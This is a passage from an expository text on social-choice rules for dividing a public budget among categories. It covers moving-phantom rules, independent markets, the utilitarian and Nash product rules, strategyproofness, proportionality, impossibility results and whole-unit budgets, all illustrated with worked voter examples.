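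Finally, voters can still manipulate the result. Nehring and Puppe prove that k voters who misreport can lower the result's depth, measured on the honest ballots, by at most 2k, but this bound does not limit how much money moves. Suppose one of the three residents in the table who want everything for the clinic minds library spending much more than road spending. If this resident reports (50, 50, 0), the count for that ballot rises from eight to nine and the result changes from (50, 25, 25) to (50, 50, 0). This lowers the depth by only one but moves a quarter of the budget.

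Nehring and Puppe contrast this limit with the average, which one voter can move to any value if ballots may contain any numbers. Budget amounts must lie between 0 and 100, so among 20 voters one ballot can move the average for a category by at most 5 points. That is a fifth of the change that one resident caused under the Tukey median, but far more voters have a reason to try to shift the result under the average.

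## Voting rules that need a stronger assumption about preferences

Strategyproof rules for three or more categories are much easier to find if a designer assumes that every voter judges budgets by the same known formula. Most theorists assume ℓ1 distance, the sum across categories of the gaps between a budget and the voter's ideal. A few assume Leontief utility, the smallest ratio of a category's amount to its ideal amount. A rule that is strategyproof under one assumption can reward lying under the other.

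### Pareto efficiency

A budget is Pareto efficient if no other budget is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. This is a modest requirement, but knowing each voter's ideal budget is not enough to check it, because it also depends on how voters rank the other budgets.

Suppose Maya and Gil have to divide a surplus among a clinic, roads and a library. Maya's ideal is (80, 20, 0) and Gil's is (80, 0, 20). Each of the three budgets below has the same score for Maya as for Gil.

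| Budget | ℓ1 distance from the ideal | Leontief utility |
|---|---|---|
| (60, 20, 20) | 40 | 0.75 |
| (66.7, 16.7, 16.7) | 33.3 | 0.83 |
| (80, 10, 10) | 20 | 0.5 |

If Maya and Gil judge budgets by ℓ1 distance, both like (80, 10, 10) best, so the other two budgets are inefficient. With Leontief utility, both like it least, because it gives roads only half of Maya's ideal amount and the library only half of Gil's.

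With two categories, the formula doesn't matter, because a budget is efficient for voters with single-peaked preferences exactly when the clinic's share lies between their lowest and highest ideal shares.

### Phantoms that rise until the budget balances

With two categories, a designer can add fixed phantom ballots to the real ones and take the median. With three, the medians usually don't sum to 100. Freeman and colleagues solve this by raising the phantoms until the medians do. Their moving-phantom rules work as follows for n voters.

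1. Place n + 1 phantoms at 0 in every category. They outnumber the voters, so every median is 0.
2. Raise the phantoms, in the same way in every category, on a schedule fixed before the vote. As they rise, each median rises or stays where it is.
3. Stop when the medians add up to 100. This moment always comes, because the total rises without jumps and would exceed 100 if every phantom reached 100.
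4. Give each category its median.

The total may stay at 100 for a while as the phantoms rise. No median changes during that time, so the exact stopping point doesn't matter.

The designer chooses only the schedule. Under the independent markets rule, the phantoms are evenly spaced at 0, t, 2t and so on up to nt, with each position capped at 100, and t grows over time. Maya and Gil are two voters, so they need three phantoms.

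| Phantoms | Clinic | Roads | Library | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 0, 20, 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 0, 30, 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

In the last row, the five numbers for the clinic are 0, 30, 60, 80 and 80, with a median of 60. For the roads they are 0, 0, 20, 30 and 60, with a median of 20. The result is (60, 20, 20), which gives the clinic 60 although both residents want 80. Both would prefer (80, 10, 10) under ℓ1 distance, so the rule is not efficient.

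The rule is named after a market whose prices give the result, but it is easier to picture as a game. Each voter gets one credit per category, to spend on that category or keep, and the town divides the budget in proportion to the credits spent. Voters who judge by ℓ1 distance spend a full credit on any category that would get less than they want, and nothing on one that would get more. Freeman and colleagues prove that the rule's result is the only budget at which nobody wants to change their spending. Here Maya and Gil each spend a full credit on the clinic, Maya spends two thirds of a credit on the roads, and Gil spends two thirds on the library. The clinic therefore gets 60% of the budget, and the roads and library get 20% each.

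The game also shows why the rule is proportional. If each voter wants the whole budget to go to a single category, each spends one credit on their preferred category and none elsewhere, so each category receives money in proportion to the number of voters who prefer it.

For Lea, Tom and Ida, the residents whose medians add up to only 70, the phantoms stop at 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100, and each category gets a third of the budget. The average of their ideal budgets is (30, 36.7, 33.3). In preliminary simulations, Freeman and colleagues also found that the independent markets rule tends to pull results towards an even split.

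### Why ℓ1 voters cannot gain by lying

The phantoms' final positions depend on the ballots, but Freeman and colleagues prove that, under any moving-phantom rule, no voter can gain by shifting them if voters judge budgets by ℓ1 distance. Their proof splits the effect of a false ballot into two parts.

1. Keep the phantoms where they stood after an honest vote and change only the liar's ballot. In each category, this is a median with fixed phantoms, so the lie can only move the result away from the liar's ideal or leave it alone. Call the total movement D.
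2. The medians may no longer add up to 100, so the phantoms have to move. All the medians that change now change in the same direction, and they move just far enough to restore the total. That is at most D points, so even if every point helps the liar, the gain only cancels the loss.

Suppose Maya reports (82, 18, 0). With the phantoms still at 0, 30 and 60, the roads fall from 20 to 18, which is 2 points away from her ideal. The total is now 98, so the phantoms move to 0, 31 and 62, and the clinic gains 2 points. The result is (62, 18, 20).

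| Maya's formula | Honest ballot: (60, 20, 20) | False ballot: (62, 18, 20) | Does she gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 distance | 40 | 40 | no |
| ℓ2 distance | 28.3 | 27.0 | yes |
| Leontief utility | 0.75 | 0.775 | yes |

Brandt and colleagues use this lie to show that independent markets is not strategyproof for Leontief voters. The ℓ2 row shows that it is also not strategyproof for people whose preferences are coordinatewise single-peaked, peak-linear and strictly convex. ℓ1 voters have nothing to gain from lying because, for them, getting a point closer to their ideal in one category exactly makes up for ending up a point farther away in another. Most other people can gain by accepting a larger gap in one category in return for a smaller gap in another.

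The proof still gives a weaker guarantee for all other voters. Whatever a voter's preferences, lying cannot reduce the total number of points by which the result differs from that voter's ideal.

### The budget with the smallest total distance

Another schedule raises the phantoms one at a time, each from 0 to 100 before the next starts. Freeman and colleagues prove that this rule always picks a budget with the smallest total ℓ1 distance from the ballots. Theorists call it the utilitarian rule because it maximises the sum of ℓ1 voters' utilities. If several budgets tie, it picks the most even one, as measured by entropy.

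For Maya and Gil, any budget that gives the clinic 80 and divides the other 20 points between the roads and the library has a total distance of 40. The rule picks the most even of these, (80, 10, 10).

The utilitarian rule is strategyproof for ℓ1 voters because it is a moving-phantom rule. It is also efficient for them, since a budget that was better for some voter and worse for none would have a smaller total distance. But it isn't proportional. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, each family votes to spend all education money on its own neighbourhood school, and the school with the most families gets everything.

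Both rules satisfy participation, which means that no ℓ1 voter does better by staying home. With two categories, the utilitarian rule is the median and independent markets is the uniform phantom rule, so a single ballot can move far more money under the utilitarian rule.

Freeman and colleagues also show that no other moving-phantom rule is efficient when the number of categories is at least the square of the number of voters. Their result left open whether a rule outside the moving-phantom family could be efficient, strategyproof and proportional.

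### Three properties that cannot go together

Brandt and colleagues prove that no rule has all three properties for ℓ1 voters if there are at least three voters and three categories. They suppose that such a rule exists and apply it to six elections with three voters. In every election, the second voter wants the whole budget to go to the roads.

| Election | First voter's ideal | Third voter's ideal | Result the rule must give |
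|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 100) | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) |
| 2 | (0, 100, 0) | (0, 0, 100) | (0, 66.7, 33.3) |
| 3 | (25, 75, 0) | (0, 0, 100) | (0, 66.7, 33.3) |
| 4 | (50, 50, 0) | (0, 0, 100) | (16.7, 50, 33.3) |
| 5 | (100, 0, 0) | (0, 50, 50) | (33.3, 50, 16.7) |
| 6 | (50, 50, 0) | (0, 50, 50) | none exists |

Proportionality settles elections 1 and 2. The others follow from the voters' chances to lie.

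- **Election 3.** The first voter could report (0, 100, 0) and get the result of election 2, which is 66.7 from her ideal. An honest ballot must do at least as well, so the library gets at most 33.3. In election 2, the first voter must not gain by reporting (25, 75, 0), so the roads get at most 66.7 in election 3. If the clinic got anything, moving a little of it to the roads would please the second voter and cost the others nothing. Efficiency therefore gives the clinic 0.
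- **Election 4.** The first voter could report (100, 0, 0) and get an even split, which is also 66.7 from her ideal. So the clinic gets at least 16.7 and the library at most 33.3, and efficiency then requires at least 50 for the roads. The first voter in election 3 must not gain by reporting (50, 50, 0), so the result must be at least 66.7 from (25, 75, 0). Only (16.7, 50, 33.3) meets all these conditions.
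- **Election 5.** This is election 4 with the clinic and the library exchanged.
- **Election 6.** The first voter could get the result of election 5 by reporting (100, 0, 0). It is 33.3 from her ideal, so the library must get at most 16.7. The third voter could get the result of election 4 by reporting (0, 0, 100), which is 33.3 from his ideal, so the library must get at least 33.3.

No budget satisfies both conditions in election 6, so no such rule exists. Brandt and colleagues extend the proof to larger electorates by adding voters who want the whole budget spent on the roads and adjusting the numbers. They extend it to more categories by adding ones that nobody wants to fund.

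The theorem also holds for ℓ∞ voters. With three categories this is the same result, because ℓ∞ and ℓ1 voters then rank budgets the same way. With four or more the proof is harder, since an efficient budget can fund a category that nobody wants. For example, if two voters have the ideals (50, 25, 25, 0) and (25, 50, 25, 0), then (37.5, 37.5, 12.5, 12.5) is efficient, because any budget that makes one voter's largest gap smaller makes the other's larger. Brandt and colleagues conjecture that the same impossibility holds for ℓ2 and every other distance in the family.

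With only two voters or two categories, some moving-phantom rules are efficient, proportional and strategyproof. With more than two of each, a rule for ℓ1 voters can have any two of these properties, but not all three. Independent markets lacks only efficiency, the utilitarian rule lacks only proportionality, and a third rule, which maximises a product of utilities adapted to ℓ1 voters, lacks only strategyproofness.

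### Multiplying Leontief utilities

If voters have Leontief utilities, a voting rule can have all three properties. The Nash product rule picks the budget that maximises the product of the voters' utilities.

For Maya and Gil, the best budget funds the clinic, Maya's roads and Gil's library at the same fraction of their ideal amounts. The clinic's ideal amount is four times each of the others, so the split is 4 : 1 : 1, or (66.7, 16.7, 16.7). Both residents get a utility of 0.83. The clinic gets less than either resident wants, because a larger share would leave the roads and the library further short.

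If three voters want everything for the clinic and two want everything for the roads, the product for a clinic share x (as a fraction) is x³(1 − x)². This is largest at x = 0.6, so the result is proportional.

Another way to describe the rule is to give each of the n voters 1/n of the budget to spend. A budget maximises the product exactly when the voters could produce it by each spending their share only on the categories that limit their utility, which are those with the smallest ratio of actual to ideal amount. Maya and Gil have 50 points each. Both spend 33.3 on the clinic, and Maya spends her other 16.7 on the roads while Gil spends his on the library.

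Lying doesn't help a Leontief voter under this rule. If Maya reports (82, 18, 0), as she did under independent markets, the result is (68.1, 14.9, 17.0). Roads get only 75% of her real ideal amount, so her utility falls from 0.83 to 0.75. The rule is also group-strategyproof, meaning no group can misreport to help one of its members without hurting another.

It satisfies core fair share, a fairness condition stronger than proportionality. Core fair share requires that no group of voters could take its proportional share of the budget and spend it so that, however the rest was spent, at least one member would be better off than under the actual result and none would be worse off. A group with 30% of the voters, for example, would control 30% of the budget. When the group is the whole electorate, this condition is Pareto efficiency.

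Core fair share guarantees a single Leontief voter among n a utility of at least 1/n, because spending 1/n of the budget in the proportions of their ideal gives the voter that much. It also means that if 30% of voters want everything for the library, the library gets at least 30% of the budget, whatever the others want. Proportionality guarantees this only when every voter wants the whole budget in one category.

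Brandt and colleagues prove that, for voters with Leontief preferences, the Nash product rule is the only continuous rule that is group-strategyproof and satisfies core fair share.

1. Take any ballots and the result that some such rule gives. Reduce each ballot to the categories that hold that voter's utility down, and scale it back up to 100. For example, if the ideal is (10, 20, 30, 40) and the result is (10, 10, 60, 20), the second and fourth categories both get half their ideal amounts, so the new ballot is (0, 33.3, 0, 66.7).
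2. Group-strategyproofness and efficiency, which core fair share implies here, prevent the result from changing when voters switch to these ballots.
3. On the new ballots, core fair share rules out every budget except the Nash product result. The Nash product rule gives that same budget for the original ballots.

Ordinary strategyproofness is enough if voters compare budgets by their smallest ratio, then break ties by the second smallest, and so on. The Nash product rule and the uniform phantom rule give the same results with two categories, so the choice between them matters only with three or more.

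The Nash product rule depends on the Leontief assumption as heavily as independent markets depends on ℓ1 distance. Suppose Maya judges budgets by ℓ1 distance instead. An honest report produces a budget 33.3 from her ideal, but reporting (76, 24, 0) produces (63.9, 20.2, 16.0), which is 32.3 away.

### Strategyproof rules without moving phantoms

Freeman and colleagues asked whether moving-phantom rules are the only continuous rules that are strategyproof for ℓ1 voters and treat all voters alike and all categories alike. They are when there are two categories, but *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) presents others for three or more.

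The construction starts with a moving-phantom rule in which all but one of the phantoms rise together. Each category gets the smaller of the highest amount on any ballot and the phantoms' common level. If this puts one category above a cap, the rule cuts it to the cap and divides the excess evenly among the others. With a cap of 60, for example, (90, 10, 0) becomes (60, 25, 15).

The cut gives voters no reason to lie. When it applies, every voter wants more than 60 for the largest category, and every other category gets at least as much as any voter wants for it. Only more money for the largest category could help anyone, and the cap prevents that.

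The rule has an obvious practical defect because the town gets (60, 25, 15) even if all the voters want (90, 10, 0). De Berg and colleagues also found a rule outside the moving-phantom family that follows unanimous ballots, but only for two voters and three categories.

In the worst case, new rules provably can't stay closer to the average than the limit for moving-phantom rules, though researchers had hoped they might. Suppose half the voters want an even split among three categories and half want everything for the clinic. Every strategyproof rule for ℓ1 voters that is continuous and treats all voters alike and all categories alike must return the even split, so the half who want only the clinic have no effect on the result. The average is (66.7, 16.7, 16.7), an ℓ1 distance of 66.7 from the even split. The Nash product rule would give (50, 25, 25), but it is not strategyproof for ℓ1 voters.

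### What proportionality costs

The utilitarian rule gives ℓ1 voters the highest total utility, so a designer who insists on proportionality has to accept a lower total. Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026) calculate how much lower in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*. They measure a voter's utility by the overlap between the result and the voter's ideal, which is the sum of the smaller of the two amounts in each category. The overlap of (60, 20, 20) with Maya's ideal is 60 + 20 + 0 = 80. Ranking budgets by overlap gives the same order as ranking them by ℓ1 distance.

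The loss is greatest when a modest group agrees and everyone else is scattered. Suppose 10 of 100 voters want everything for a park and each of the other 90 wants everything for a different project. A proportional rule gives the park 10% and each project 1%. Each park supporter has an overlap of 10 percentage points and each of the other voters has an overlap of 1, for a total of 190. Giving everything to the park raises the total to 1,000, or 5.3 times as much.

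In general, the best guarantee for any proportional rule is that the utilitarian total is at most about n/(2√n − 1) times the rule's own total with n voters, and at most (√m + 1)/2 times that total with m categories. Most city budgets have few broad categories, so the second bound is the useful one. It is 1.37 with three categories and 1.62 with five.

Cembrano and colleagues introduce a moving-phantom rule, UtilProp, that meets both bounds. Its phantoms rise one at a time, as in the utilitarian rule, but each stops at its place in the uniform phantom rule. With two voters, the phantoms stop at 100, 50 and 0. For Maya and Gil, UtilProp gives (80, 10, 10), the budget that both prefer under ℓ1 distance. No proportional moving-phantom rule has a higher total overlap than UtilProp on any set of ballots. The ratio for independent markets can grow in proportion to the number of voters.

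UtilProp therefore seems a better choice than independent markets for ℓ1 voters who want proportionality, although the impossibility theorem means it can't always be efficient.

Cembrano and colleagues also study decomposable rules, which meet a stronger fairness requirement than proportionality. The budget they return can always be split into equal parts, one per voter, so that no voter's part goes to a category that gets more than that voter wants. No decomposable rule that treats categories alike is strategyproof. For example, if the ballots are (50, 50, 0) and (33.3, 33.3, 33.3), such a rule must return an even split, whose overlap with the first voter's ideal is 66.7. If that voter instead reports (41.7, 29.2, 29.2), the rule returns exactly that budget, and its overlap with the voter's true ideal is 70.8.

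### Budgets in whole units

Many budgets come in units, such as conference hours, teaching posts or steps of €10,000. Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke (2025), in *Discrete Budget Aggregation*, study budget aggregation for ℓ1 voters when every category must get a whole number of units.

Independent markets stops being strategyproof when its result is rounded by any of several standard methods, including Hamilton's, which governments have used to divide parliamentary seats. The utilitarian rule stays strategyproof under Hamilton's method if the order of the categories settles ties.

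A safer approach is to build the units into the phantoms. At each step, one phantom in one category moves up by one unit, until the medians add up to the budget. All such rules are strategyproof if voters also vote in whole units. They can't treat all categories alike, because one category's phantoms have to move first. If two voters disagree about a single teaching post, the order of moves decides which category gets it. One version is as close to proportional as whole units allow. If each voter wants the whole budget to go to a single category, not necessarily the same one, this version gives every category its proportional share rounded up or down.

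Whole-unit rules can't be much fairer than that. Suppose a group's proportional share of the budget is at least one unit, and all its voters want money for the same category. It is natural to require that at least one of them sees some money go to a category they want to fund. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues prove, with the help of a computer, that no strategyproof rule that treats voters alike can guarantee this.

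If voters can write any percentages but the result must be in whole units, and there are at least three categories, then any strategyproof rule that can produce every whole-unit budget is a dictatorship. The ballot should therefore use the same units as the budget. If that is impossible, the town can round each ballot to the nearest whole-unit budget before counting. A voter may then gain by lying, but by at most one unit of ℓ1 distance per category, or 3 points with three categories and units of 1%.

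### Matching rules to poll questions

Before choosing a rule for ℓ1 voters, a pollster can ask respondents whether they prefer the result of an honest ballot or the result of a lie. Software computes both results from the respondent's ideal and some made-up ballots for other voters. If the ideal is (80, 20, 0) and the only other ballot is (80, 0, 20), an honest ballot under independent markets gives (60, 20, 20), while reporting (85, 15, 0) gives (65, 15, 20). Both results are 40 points from the ideal in ℓ1 distance. A respondent who clearly prefers (65, 15, 20) would gain by lying, whatever formula best describes their preferences.

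The table lists what each rule needs in order to be strategyproof. The last column refers to the Israeli polls by Amster and colleagues.

| Rule | How voters must judge budgets | Question that tests it | Did respondents meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median or uniform phantom rule, two categories | Single-peaked preferences | Mixture questions with two categories | Unknown, because the polls had at least three categories |
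| Independent markets, UtilProp or the utilitarian rule | ℓ1 distance | Near/far questions, pairs on which ℓ1 and another formula disagree, and honest result against result of a lie | Only in part: most screened respondents did well on mixture questions and better on near/far questions, but ℓ2 voters would pass both tests |
| Whole-unit phantom rules | ℓ1 distance, with ballots in whole units | The same questions, in those units | The same partial evidence |
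| Nash product rule | Leontief utility | Pairs on which Leontief and another formula disagree | Apparently not: in one small poll, nobody chose the Leontief option every time |
| Average | No realistic assumption is enough | None | Does not apply |
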